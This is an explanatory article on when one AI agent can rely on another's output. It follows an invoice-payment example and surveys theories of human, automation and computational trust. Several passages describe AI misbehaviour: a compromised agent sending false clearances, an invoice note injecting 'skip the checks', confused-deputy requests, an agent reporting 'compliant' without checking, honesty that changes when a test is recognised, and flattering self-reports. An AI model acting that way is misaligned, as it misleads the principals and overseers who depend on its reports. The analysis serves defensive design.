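# Trust between AI agents: when one agent can rely on another's output

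## What it means for one AI agent to rely on another

Trust between AI agents concerns when one agent can act on another's output without checking it first. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a large language model plus the software that runs it in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through tools such as a database query, observes the result and plans again. Organisations have begun to split work among several such agents, so one agent's output becomes another's input. The receiving agent then depends on work it did not do and often cannot see. People have long depended on colleagues, suppliers and machines in the same way, and much of the debate is about how far ideas from those settings apply to AI agents.

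Suppose a company uses two agents to pay its suppliers. A screening agent looks up the payee of each payment order on a sanctions list, the official register of people and firms that the company may not lawfully pay, and writes "compliant" or "blocked". A payment agent reads that word and, if it is "compliant", releases the money without checking the sanctions list itself.

Verbs such as "rely" and "decide" describe patterns of behaviour here. Reid and colleagues similarly say that an agent "plans" if it produces what would count as planning in a person, without implying anything about its understanding or intent.

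### What the payment agent receives

An agent that relies on a screening agent receives a line of text saying that a payee is "compliant." It cannot tell from this text which model wrote the line, which copy of the sanctions list the screening agent opened, whether the search tool returned an error that the screening agent concealed, or whether the screening agent checked the payee but skipped the payee's owners.

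Current tools are designed to hide an agent's intermediate work from the agent that relies on it. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes how a main agent hands a task to a subagent, which has its own working memory. The subagent's tool calls and their results stay in that memory, and only its final message returns to the main agent. The main agent may then shorten that message before a person reads it.

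An agent has no better view of another agent's work when the two belong to different companies. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google first published in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, starts from the assumption that the other agent is opaque. The delegating agent gets an "agent card" (a file that describes the other agent and how to reach it), a task identifier, the states the task passes through, messages, and the finished product. It does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The task state "completed" shows only that the work has ended, not how good it is, so a search that missed a sanctioned firm ends in the same state as one that would have caught it.

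The agent card is also a self-description. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) points out that agents route work according to what other agents declare about themselves, and that no mechanism in the chain detects when an agent declares one capability and exercises another. Red Hat wrote the post to introduce its testing tool, so it has a reason to stress the gap. Still, Ghumare describes the card similarly, as containing the list of skills that a routing agent reads when it picks a partner.

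The payment agent could repeat the screening agent's search, but then the same work is done twice and the screening agent contributes little except delay. Anthropic advises delegation for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main agent's conversation with logs and files it will never need again. A main agent that reads all those files to confirm a summary loses that benefit. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, *Contextual Trust* (2023) similarly presents trust in general as a way for an agent to extend its own agency, because the world holds more information than any one agent can take into account. Repeating the search may also add less safety than it seems to, since two agents on the same model can misread the same order in the same way.

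The payment agent could check only some orders, opening the list for large sums, for a supplier's first invoice, or for one order in twenty. We need some vocabulary to say which of these is sensible.

### The basic terms

The company in the example is the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. The screening agent is the upstream agent, which produces an output, and the payment agent is the downstream agent, which receives the output and acts on it. Passing an output or a task from one agent to the other is a handoff. Here the screening agent passes on a compliance judgement, a statement that a case meets a rule. A mistaken "compliant" is harder to notice than an obvious error, such as a total of minus four million, because it can look the same as a correct judgement.

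Reliance means acting on another's output as if it were correct. Verification means checking the output against evidence other than the sender's word, which takes time or money. The payment agent can verify the screening agent's output by checking the sanctions list, but not by asking the screening agent whether it is sure, since that answer comes from the same source. Trust is a stance towards another actor that makes one willing to rely on it with little or no checking, and trustworthiness is the property of that other actor that would justify the stance.

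An agent can rely on another without trusting it. Suppose a programmer has given the payment agent a fixed rule to release payment whenever the screening agent returns "compliant". The payment agent relies on the screening agent completely, and no number of bad verdicts would change what it does. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), which measures trust in experiments, would not count this as trust. It measures how much less an agent checks a partner's work when checking uses up resources. The reduction must depend on the partner's history and be specific to that partner. The agent must also risk a loss if the partner is wrong, and the reduction must not come from the agent already knowing the answer. By that standard, agents in many working pipelines rely heavily on one another without any trust. Whether they *should* rely so heavily is still an open question, and a more pressing one for the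 principal.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes the two terms differently, using "reliance" when people attribute no intent to a machine and "trust" when they do. Its notion of warranted trust, which is trust caused by the other party's trustworthiness, is more useful for the payment case. If the payment agent drops its checks because the screening agent writes in confident legal prose, the trust is unwarranted, even if the screening agent is excellent. The paper limits this definition to human trust in AI, partly because dealings among people involve complications such as "chains" of trust. A pipeline of agents is such a chain, so applying the definition here requires some care.

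Two papers describe reliance between agents using promise theory, which models agents as independent parties that can promise only their own behaviour. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) treats dependence on another agent as a gamble, because the dependent agent can wait for the outcome but cannot compel it. The paper splits trust into an estimate, built up from experience, of how likely the other agent is to keep its promise, and how often the dependent agent checks on it. A simple system with no experience may have to start from a fifty-fifty guess. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bases trustworthiness on the receiver's assessment of a party's record in keeping one specific promise, and allows the receiver to watch more closely after a breach.

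It is worth defining trustworthiness in relation to a specific promise, since an agent that is good at matching names against a sanctions list may be poor at spotting forged invoices. Equating trustworthiness with a record is less safe. If a vendor replaces the screening agent's model overnight, the agent keeps its old record but has a new error rate. "Trustworthiness" is therefore best used for the property itself, with the record treated as evidence of it.

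Finally, calibrated reliance means that an agent relies more on a partner that is actually more reliable, and checks more when more is at stake. The payment agent will eventually pay a sanctioned firm if it checks too little, but too much checking delays payments to honest suppliers and repeats work that was fine. Deciding how much checking is enough requires a formal model of error rates and of the harm caused by errors and by unnecessary checks.

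### Four questions inside one

"Can I trust this agent?" runs together at least four questions:

- Identity: who sent the message?
- Authority: did the principal authorise the sender to send it?
- Correctness: is the content true?
- Goal: does the sender pursue the same end as the receiver?

A company may receive an order to pay a trading firm whose name the supplier has transliterated from Russian. If the sanctions list spells the name differently, a screening agent that searches only for the spelling on the order will find nothing and report "compliant". The payment agent can confirm from a valid signature that the screening agent sent the verdict, and the screening agent is acting within the authority the company gave it to clear payments. The verdict is still false, and the money goes to a sanctioned firm even though both agents were working towards lawful payments.

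Credentials can prove identity and record authority, but they would not have helped with the misspelled firm. *Trustworthy Agent Network* (Yao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that complying with a protocol can ensure that a message is well-formed and properly attributed while its content remains unsafe. It is a vision paper, but the misspelled firm is enough to establish this claim without an experiment.

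A check on messages between agents can be narrow. In Anthropic's own software, for example, a subagent's final message is scanned for text that imitates system instructions or the start of a new speaker's turn before the main agent reads it. According to Anthropic, the scan neutralises such imitations and may add a warning, but never removes or rewords what the subagent wrote. This is a sensible defence against text that imitates a higher authority, but it does not catch a false report of "compliant".

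Identity and authority can fail on their own. Yao and colleagues give the example of a chat message that asks for an urgent transfer of $480,000 to a vendor's "updated" account and says the chief financial officer has already approved it. The receiving agent has to find out who wrote the message and whether the approval exists, and it cannot tell either from the text alone. Reid and colleagues observe that receiving agents tend to treat upstream requests as authorized. An agent that lacks permission to do something can therefore get it done by asking an agent that has permission. Security engineers call this failure the confused deputy.

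An agent's goals are harder to see from outside, and they can differ even between agents in a single company. Yao and colleagues describe a "safety agent" and an "optimization agent" that define a shared goal slightly differently, and whose interaction produces a state that complies with the rules but is dangerous. In the payment case, the company might instruct the screening agent to clear the queue by noon and the payment agent to avoid unlawful payments. Both instructions come from the same principal, but they conflict when a name is doubtful.

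The extreme case is an agent under hostile control. The closest published match to the running example is in FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, an entry in a risk framework for the financial industry. In it, a compromised fraud-detection agent sends false clearances to payment agents, which let fraudulent transactions through. FINOS treats this as a security breach, while the misspelled name was an honest error, but the payment agent receives the same clearance in both cases. Honest errors cluster on difficult cases, such as unusual spellings, and an agent's past record gives some idea of how often they occur. An attacker can keep that record spotless and send a single false clearance for the payment that matters. A good record is therefore weak evidence that an agent's future output will be correct, unless there is also good reason to trust its goals.

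### Whose reliance?

*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates three trust relationships by who does the relying. In developer–agent trust, an individual programmer relies on an agent and can inspect, change or reject its output. In agent–agent trust, one agent relies on another's output, often without human inspection in between. In organisation–system trust, a team or company relies on the behaviour of a whole system or on what it leaves behind, which raises matters of governance and accountability. In the payment example, the relying parties would be a clerk who reads the screening agent's verdict before deciding, the payment agent that acts on the verdict, and the company that runs the whole arrangement.

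The paper's example is a software pipeline in which ChatGPT drafts the plan, Claude the requirements and Claude Code the architecture, which a developer approves once and never reads again. GitHub Copilot writes code based on that architecture, two other agents review and test the code, and the developer accepts it. The developer is then relying on Claude Code through Copilot, a dependence that a diagram of direct handoffs would not show. The paper traces this worry to Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run. Thompson's point was that anyone who runs a program also relies on the tools that built it.

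Different reliance relationships require different evidence. An assumption in the architecture may be harmless while agents are still discussing the design, but once Copilot has written code that depends on it, later agents treat it as settled. Similarly, the company's finance director may see a ledger of completed payments without ever seeing the compliance judgements that each payment depended on.

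The paper is inconsistent about which agent relies on the other. In its text, Copilot relies on Claude Code's architecture, but its table of relationships lists Claude Code as the trustor and Copilot as the trustee for the same document. Both readings make sense, because a design is of little use unless the coder follows it, just as a "blocked" verdict protects nobody if the payment agent ignores it. However, the downstream agent decides whether to check before acting.

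V and colleagues suggest that, for that decision, each output come with a short record of which agent produced it, what evidence supports it and what remains unresolved. The payment agent might have learned from such a record that the screening agent had searched only one spelling. But the record would still have been the screening agent's own account of its work, and the paper does not settle where anyone should validate it. The framework is conceptual, and V and colleagues claim no empirical support for it.

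### Where agents already hand work to agents

Coding is the clearest case. Reid and colleagues report that widely used commercial coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. V and colleagues note that ChatDev and MetaGPT, two research systems for automated software development, pass intermediate outputs from agent to agent with limited checks on their meaning between stages. Tests can still catch mistakes in code later, whereas a mistaken sanctions verdict can be caught only if someone goes back to the sanctions list.

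Insurance is a closer parallel to the payment. Reid and colleagues describe a triage agent that passes a claim to an assessment agent as a set of fixed fields, such as policy number, incident date and amount. They list Allianz's Nemo among the agents that already assess and resolve simple claims. Fixed fields make omissions visible, which ordinary prose may not do. In their travel example, a booking agent receives a prose request with no departure airport, assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the request had an empty field for the airport, the agent would stop and ask. A field can still hold a wrong value, and two firms may use a word such as "authorised" in different senses.

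Purchasing negotiations mostly do not yet have AI agents on both sides. Pactum supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but Reid and colleagues describe the supplier's side as human for now. The same is largely true in freight, where HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with carriers.

Consultations with a selection of companies in mid-2026 found that organisations rarely connect agents by design outside coding. Where firms do chain agents for customer service, the first agent often passes on the entire original request so that the next can check it directly. The payment agent in the example has only the verdict, and a wrong handoff there moves money. Companies have the tools to build this kind of arrangement, and coding pipelines already resemble it.

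## What theories of human trust assume, and where the assumptions fail between agents

Research on trust long predates AI agents. Management scholars have studied why a manager takes a risk on an employee, philosophers have asked how trusting people differs from relying on them, and engineers have studied why pilots and plant operators rely on automation too much or too little. A company could apply advice from any of these fields to its screening agent and payment agent. Whether the advice works depends on its assumptions about the two parties.

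### Trust between people

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most widely used definition of trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. A manager acts on trust when she hands an important account to an employee and will suffer if the employee mishandles it. The willingness is separate from the act. The manager hands over the account only if her trust is greater than the risk in the situation, so she may give an employee a small account but refuse the same employee a large one.

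Mayer and colleagues attribute trust to the truster's beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a domain, so a good analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer. Benevolence is the other party's wish to help the truster for reasons other than self-interest, as a mentor might wish to help a protégé. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster accepts. Trusters also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. After each risk they take, trusters revise their beliefs about the other party based on the outcome.

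The same paper distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. Two employees may cooperate without trusting each other because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, which leaves them little risk. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody would want to be vulnerable to him. The definition also requires an identifiable other party whom the truster sees as acting by choice, so a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it in this sense.

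*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) draws a similar distinction in moral terms. To trust people is to depend on their good will, whereas one can rely on their habits, fears or greed without trusting them. Shoppers who no longer trust their neighbours may still rely on fear of security guards to deter anyone from poisoning the food. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his regular walks. If he had slept in, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Philosophers of trust generally accept this distinction, and *The Problem of Trust* also separates trust from mere reliance while granting that trust essentially involves reliance.

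Baier also describes trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B usually has some discretion over how to look after C, and can fail by doing too much as well as too little. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and repaints it. He may mean well, but decorating was not part of what he was entrusted to do.

### Trust in automation

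Studies of automation start from accidents. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. It also describes the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automation too little, rejecting automatic controllers and losing much of their benefit.

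Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named these failures. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor a machine badly or to let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect of a machine that would have helped, often caused by frequent false alarms. Designers often set alarms without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one payment order in a thousand goes to a sanctioned firm, and the screening agent blocks 99% of those orders but also 1% of the lawful ones. Only about one "blocked" verdict in eleven is then correct, and a clerk who reviews the verdicts may start to approve blocked orders without checking them. Parasuraman and Riley add a third failure, abuse, in which designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human operator.

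Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help achieve the truster's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They adapt Mayer and colleagues' three grounds for trust to machines. Ability becomes performance (what the machine does), integrity becomes process (how its algorithms work), and benevolence becomes purpose (why its designers built it).

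They also give three measures of how well trust fits the machine. Trust is well calibrated if it matches the machine's capability. It has good resolution if a large change in capability produces a similarly large change in trust. It has high specificity if it tracks the machine's separate functions, or its changes from one moment to the next, instead of reflecting a single average. A clerk whose trust met all three would accept the screening agent's verdict on an exact name match, check the list for a transliterated name, and be warier the day after a software update.

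### Motives and sanctions

A human compliance officer may report honestly because she cares about her colleagues, because she thinks lying is wrong, or because she could lose her job. Mayer and colleagues would call the first two motives benevolence and integrity and treat them as grounds for trust, while fear of dismissal supports cooperation without trust. The company can depend on her whatever her motive, and it rarely needs to know which it is.

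A screening agent offers fewer such supports, since it has no salary or professional licence to lose. The company can replace the agent after it clears a sanctioned firm, which protects later payments, but the prospect of replacement deters the agent only if it considers consequences to itself. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, point out that language models have no memory beyond a single session unless someone supplies the history. An agent that the company reprimands on Monday may therefore start Tuesday's work with no memory of the reprimand.

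Present agents, as companies usually deploy them, have nothing to lose from penalties, though an agent with a lasting memory, a long-term goal and its own budget would. Penalties can also work on the people behind an agent. If an outside vendor supplies the sanctions-screening agent under a contract that makes the vendor pay when the agent misses a sanctioned party, the company can rely on the vendor's wish to avoid damages, much as Baier's shopper relies on the shopkeeper's concern for profit. If the company built both agents itself, it has no outside party to hold to account.

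There is no agreed test for whether a language model can bear anyone good will, so good will, Baier's ground for trust, can't yet justify trusting any agent. The behaviour that integrity produces in a person is easier to test for than good will. The company can tell the screening agent to clear the queue by noon, disable its search tool, and see whether it reports that it could not check or writes "compliant" anyway. An agent that writes "compliant" without checking is unfit for the job, whatever its motives, if it has any.

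Mayer and colleagues warn that strong controls make trustworthiness hard to see, because observers may attribute good conduct to the controls. Such a test poses the same problem if the agent can recognise it, since the agent might be less honest when it isn't being tested.

### The same actor behind the same name

In Mayer and colleagues' model, the truster learns from outcomes: when an employee handles one account well, the manager becomes more willing to hand over the next. This experience is useful only if the employee stays much the same. People change, through illness or a new loyalty, but usually slowly and with some outward sign. There is no such sign when the screening agent's model is replaced overnight. A new system prompt, a changed search tool or an outdated copy of the sanctions list can alter the agent's behavior just as much, even if its model stays the same.

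This assumption fails only in some deployments. The company can fix the model version, instructions and tools, and start a new record after any change, as it would for a new employee. If a thousand copies of one fixed configuration screen payments for many firms, the company can pool their errors into a record that no single officer could build in a career, provided the firms' payment orders are similar enough.

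Theories of human trust also partly explain how trust can survive a change of personnel. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. Similarly, a bank's customers keep their accounts when the cashier leaves. In such cases, people trust the institution that selects, trains and supervises whoever fills the post. The company could apply the same idea to the screening agent if somebody tests every new version before it goes into service. Without that testing, the screening agent's name gives the payment agent no such assurance.

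The truster also has to retain its memory of past interactions. A payment agent that starts each session afresh cannot learn from last month's false clearance. A log of past verdicts and their outcomes would fix this if the payment agent received the relevant entries before each decision.

### Two reviewers, one mistake

Firms often limit the damage from misplaced trust by asking a second officer to approve large payments. This works to the extent that the two officers make different mistakes. The model of Mayer and colleagues doesn't require a second approver, since it covers one truster and one trusted party.

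Suppose two reviewers each miss 2% of sanctioned payees. If their errors are independent, both miss the same payee in 4 of every 10,000 cases. If they always miss the same names, that rises to 200 in 10,000, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Real pairs fall somewhere in between.

Two agents built on the same model are likely to be less independent than two built on different models. Buyl and colleagues ran all their conversations between two instances of the same model, and they observe that this setup is common in multi-agent systems because it avoids having to manage several models. Models from different developers aren't necessarily independent either, since they may share training data.

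Human reviewers share errors too, especially if they had the same training or read the same incomplete file. How far the assumption of independence fails therefore depends on the deployment. For the payment agent, the source of the evidence matters more than the number of opinions. A second agent that runs the same spelling through the same search tool would repeat the error, while a plain program that tries every standard transliteration might catch it.

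### Who bears the loss

Both theories of trust between people depend on vulnerability. For Mayer and colleagues, the truster must have something important at stake, and for Baier, the truster must value what is entrusted. If the screening agent wrongly clears a firm, the company pays the fine and its managers answer to the regulator, but the payment agent loses nothing. It will process the next order the same way unless somebody changes it.

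When an agent acts on a principal's behalf, the agent does the relying, but the principal suffers if the trust is misplaced. The same is true of human employees, since a clerk does not pay the company's fine. Employers narrow this gap with bonuses, career prospects and the threat of dismissal, and a clerk who cares about the firm narrows it further. Designers of a payment agent have to use other means. They can state in its instructions how much harm a false clearance or a needless delay would do, or train it on tasks in which unchecked errors lower its score.

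These measures can make the payment agent as cautious as a vulnerable person would be, but it is doubtful that they make the agent itself vulnerable. On a strict reading of Mayer and colleagues, the company is the truster, and the agent is one of the means by which it takes the risk. This reading is useful in practice because it leaves the decision about how much risk to accept with the company, which will pay for any losses.

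### Confident reports and hidden instructions

People usually take years to become fluent in a subject, so a lawyer who speaks easily about sanctions law has probably studied it. Tone and hesitation also carry some information. Lee and See cite work in which people judged trustworthiness partly from facial expressions and the way others talked.

These cues were never very reliable. In research that Lee and See review, software that phrased its advice with "definitely" appealed to dominant people, and software that used "perhaps" appealed to submissive ones. People were more likely to accept advice whose phrasing matched their personality, but that match has no bearing on whether the advice was right.

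A language model weakens the link further, because it can write like a sanctions lawyer without having opened the sanctions list. Receiving agents may also respond to the sender's manner. Buyl and colleagues put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 through short exchanges designed to build trust, or told the model in its instructions that it had a good relationship with its partner. Each method made the models easier to persuade, even when the partner's arguments stayed the same. These are older models, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

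This failure is a limitation of present models, and training could reduce it. If an agent were right nine times in ten when it claimed 90% confidence about the company's own orders, its stated confidence would be useful evidence. The problem is also smaller in a pipeline that passes only the word "compliant", since one word leaves little room for persuasive phrasing.

Theories of human trust also take for granted that someone reading a colleague's report can tell findings from orders, and knows whether the colleague has the authority to give orders. A language model receives both its principal's instructions and the other agent's report as text, and has to infer which is which. Suppose a supplier writes in the notes field of an invoice that it has been pre-approved and that ownership checks should be skipped. If the screening agent copies the note into its report and the payment agent skips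 the checks, the supplier has controlled a decision that the company never entrusted to it.

Baier's babysitter, who decides to paint the nursery, also oversteps what he was entrusted with, but he has to do the painting himself, whereas the sentence in the invoice changes what the payment agent does. A person can fall for a forged order too, but a clerk who reads "skip the checks" on a supplier's invoice will normally see that the supplier has no authority to waive them.

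Present models are susceptible to this failure, but whether it can occur depends on the pipeline's design. An ordinary program can sit between the two agents, accept only "compliant" or "blocked", and discard everything else. No instruction can then pass through the field, although a false verdict still can. The payment agent also loses any honest warning the screening agent might have added, so the company may want extra fixed values such as "owner not checked".

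### Why research on people and AI fits no better

Because the screening agent is a machine, theories of trust in automation may seem to fit it better than theories of trust between colleagues. Lee and See distinguish trust in automation from trust in people. Automation has no intentions of its own, although it embodies those of its designers. It also lacks the symmetry of human relationships, in which each party knows that the other is forming a view of it.

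In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew that an automatic controller would take over, while others believed it would be another operator, although the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust in the partner predicted delegation more strongly when participants knew it was a machine. When they thought it was a person, their choice also depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared. One explanation is that people feel ultimately responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a colleague.

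That work accounts for the trusted party being an AI, but it still assumes that the truster is a person. Between agents, the truster is an AI too. Buyl and colleagues make part of this point when they call human trust in AI one-sided and treat trust between language models as dyadic, like trust between two people. Calling it dyadic recognizes that each agent can adjust to the other, but doesn't imply that either has a person's knowledge or stakes.

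The person in automation studies usually knows things that the machine does not. A ship's officer can look at the sea, and an operator quoted by Lee and See used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire. People also notice trouble before they can explain it. In a gambling experiment described in the same review, healthy participants showed a bodily stress response and began to avoid risky choices before they recognised them as risky. The payment agent receives only the information its designers give it. If that is just the word "compliant", the agent has no other evidence that could make it suspicious.

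People have limited attention. Parasuraman and Riley list workload and poorly visible indicators among the reasons operators miss a machine's failures. An agent does not get bored on the four-hundredth order, and it can check the sanctions list as readily at midnight as at nine in the morning. Its checks still take time and money, and very long inputs may degrade its work, but remedies for operator fatigue do not apply to it.

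The usual remedies are therefore much less effective. Lee and See recommend interfaces and training that show operators the purpose, process and performance of the automation. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) similarly describe definitions of trust in automation that begin with an accurate mental model that lets the operator understand the system and predict its behaviour. An explanation helps an operator who can compare it with something else. An explanation from the screening agent gives the payment agent only more text from the source in doubt, unless it includes something the payment agent can check, such as the list entry that the search returned.

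Training and warnings also work differently for agents. A human operator who has seen a simulated failure remembers the lesson on the next shift, but the company must add that lesson to the payment agent's instructions, memory or model. If the payment agent is warned that the screening agent can make mistakes, it may make a useful check, check every order or change nothing, so the company has to test how it responds.

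Asking an agent how much it trusts another is an unreliable way to measure its trust. Buyl and colleagues gave three models a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess trust between close partners, then compared the answers with the models' behaviour in investment games and under persuasion. Stated trust was either barely correlated with trusting behaviour or strongly negatively correlated with it. The researchers suspect that the models' stated trust was mostly flattery of the partner.

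### Whether trust between agents is trust at all

A critic could conclude that the word "trust" does not apply between agents. The definition in Mayer and colleagues requires volition, Baier's requires good will, and nobody has shown that an AI agent has either in the sense they intend. On this view, the payment agent relies on the screening agent as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time, and the company should speak only of reliability.

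The comparison with Kant's walks is imperfect, however. His neighbours relied on a habit he kept for his own reasons, whereas the company has given the screening agent a job, with discretion over how to treat a doubtful name. The agent can fail by overstepping its task as well as by doing it badly. This is much of the structure Baier describes when one party entrusts something to another, but without the good will. And even if the screening agent cannot betray anyone, a vendor who knowingly sold a defective one could betray the company.

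One long-standing view holds that trust does not require a human truster. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed their theory of trust with artificial agents in mind, and Lee and See cite them among those who expected trust to matter more as software turned from tools into agents. *Trust Between AI Agents* defines trust by how much checking an agent gives up when checking uses resources. Under that definition, an experimenter can observe trust in any system that makes choices. Feelings and motives may explain why people check less, but they are not part of the definition.

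In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) count an agent's reliance as calibrated if it picks the action with the lowest expected cost. This includes both the immediate cost and the cost of the remaining steps, assuming the best choices from then on. Their benchmark has 324 scenarios with three decisions each. In each scenario, the model may rely on a partner, pay for a check, help the partner or take over the work, and the rules are explicit enough to compute the best action exactly.

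The strongest of seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three decisions correctly in 314 scenarios, while the weakest did so in 56.5% of them. Several models responded to evidence in the right direction but still chose badly. In one contract scenario, the cheapest policy was to keep an ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and move to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 used the performance contract after success and a more protective one after failure. In another scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that lowered the expected later loss by only 0.046.

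These are calibration errors, and Chu and Huang could find and measure them without asking whether any model felt trust. The older terms "misuse" and "disuse" also describe them. The claim that the concept of trust cannot transfer to AI agents is therefore too strong. Baier's richer notion of trust may well not transfer, along with betrayal and gratitude, but a company doesn't need that notion to work out when its payment agent should open the sanctions list.

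The benchmark gives the model grounds for trust. Each scenario describes how the partner performs, what each action costs and what feedback it will produce. In one scenario, a software change affects the partner's work in a single area, and the description identifies that area. With this information, the best model almost always chose the right action.

The payment agent starts with only the word "compliant" from the screening agent. A person hearing it from a compliance officer would also consider the officer's reputation, her manner, her fear of dismissal and a second colleague's approval. Between agents, each of these grounds for trust fails or weakens unless somebody rebuilds it. The company would have to give the payment agent the screening agent's error rate on different kinds of names, notice of any change to the screening agent's model or tools, the cost of a wrong payment and of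 a delayed one, and at least one source of evidence that does not pass through the screening agent.

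## Formal models of when to accept and when to check

Computer scientists wrote formulas for trust between software agents decades before those agents ran on language models. Most of the formulas turn a partner's track record into a score. Deciding whether the partner's output is worth checking also takes a short calculation from decision theory.

### A threshold for cooperation

*Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994) represents trust as a number that artificial agents can compute and act on. The number ranges from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1, blind trust. Marsh excludes +1 because he holds that trust requires an agent to consider its partner, and an agent with blind trust no longer does so.

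The model has three kinds of trust. Basic trust is an agent's general disposition, which it builds up from all its past experience. General trust is its trust in one particular partner. Situational trust is its trust in that partner for one kind of task, since a man may trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. An agent computes situational trust as follows:

situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

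Utility is what the agent stands to gain, and importance is how much the task matters to it at the time. The agent estimates general trust from past dealings with the partner in similar situations. An optimistic agent uses the highest trust value from those dealings, a pessimistic one the lowest, and a realistic one the average.

The agent then compares the result with a cooperation threshold:

threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

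The agent cooperates if its situational trust is above the threshold. For example, if the payment agent has a utility of 0.8, an importance of 0.5 and a general trust in the screening agent of 0.9, its situational trust is 0.36. With a risk of 0.45 and a competence of 0.9, the threshold is 0.25, so the agent releases the payment. For a larger payment with a risk of 0.72, the threshold rises to 0.40 and the agent holds the money back.

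Importance multiplies both sides of this comparison, so it cancels out and affects neither decision. Marsh also considers dividing the threshold by importance for urgent jobs that somebody has to do, in which case importance does affect the outcome. In another version he adds general trust to competence, which he notes sometimes gives absurd results. If the agent strongly distrusts an incompetent partner, the sum and the threshold are both negative, and a very risky task can pass. eCampusOntario's *And so, to Calculations*, a 2021 textbook chapter by Marsh, returns to the simpler threshold and suggests that trust should fall faster after a bad experience than it rises after a good one.

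An agent using the model needs a memory of earlier dealings and a rating of the partner's competence in each, which it can record only after the outcome is known. For a complete stranger, it has to estimate competence from its own basic trust and the importance of the task. It also needs an estimate of risk, and Marsh admits he has few concrete answers about how to get one. The agent's basic choice is whether to cooperate, and the formula has no term for the effort of checking.

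### Beliefs about competence and willingness

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone treat trust as a set of beliefs instead of a single number. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their view as follows. An agent that trusts a partner believes the partner is competent, willing and predictable. These beliefs are relative to the agent's goal. A payment agent that aims to make only lawful payments needs different things from its partner than one that aims to empty the queue.

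A failure of any of these qualities can produce a false "compliant". If the screening agent searched only one spelling of a name, it lacked competence. If it skipped the search to meet a noon deadline, it lacked willingness, at least in the behavioural sense. If it finds a firm on one run and misses it on the next, it is unpredictable. The company would respond to the first failure with a better search tool, the second with a different instruction and the third with repeated runs, but a single error rate would not show which of these it needs.

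The model therefore requires more evidence than a record of right and wrong verdicts. The company could give the screening agent the same doubtful name several times, with and without the deadline, and compare the results. Debnath and colleagues observe that belief-based models are hard to use at scale because the mental states they represent are difficult to implement.

An agent built on a language model can write out its beliefs about a partner in plain words, but this may not remove the difficulty. Debnath and colleagues also looked for a representation of trust in GPT-J-6B, a small, old open model. They recorded the model's internal activity on one-line stories about two colleagues, some showing a quality such as willingness and others its opposite. The model's representation of trust was closest to the concepts in Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, followed by those in Marsh's model.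 This is evidence about which concepts the model associates with trust, but not about whether an agent with those associations would check a partner's work at the right moments.

### The beta reputation score

Online marketplaces needed something simpler, because a buyer usually knows little about a seller except how earlier buyers rated him. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that uses only the number of good outcomes, r, and bad outcomes, s:

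score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

The formula starts by assuming that a partner's true success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability with new evidence, then turns the counts into a curve called a beta distribution. The score is the average of that curve and estimates the chance that the next outcome will be good. A partner with no record scores 0.5, and one with seven good outcomes and one bad scores 8/10, or 0.8. If the company has checked 20 of the screening agent's verdicts and found them all correct, the agent scores 21/22, or 0.955.

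The counts must include only outcomes that somebody has verified. If the payment agent accepts the next 980 verdicts without checking them, the score should stay at 0.955, because nobody knows whether those verdicts were right, and Jøsang and Ismail give no weight to feedback of zero good and zero bad. An agent that counted every uneventful payment as a success would raise the score to 1,001/1,002, or 0.999, without any new evidence.

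Waiting for complaints would not solve this problem, because complaints reveal false "blocked" verdicts but not false "compliant" ones. An honest supplier whose payment the screening agent blocked will probably complain, but a sanctioned firm that received its money will not.

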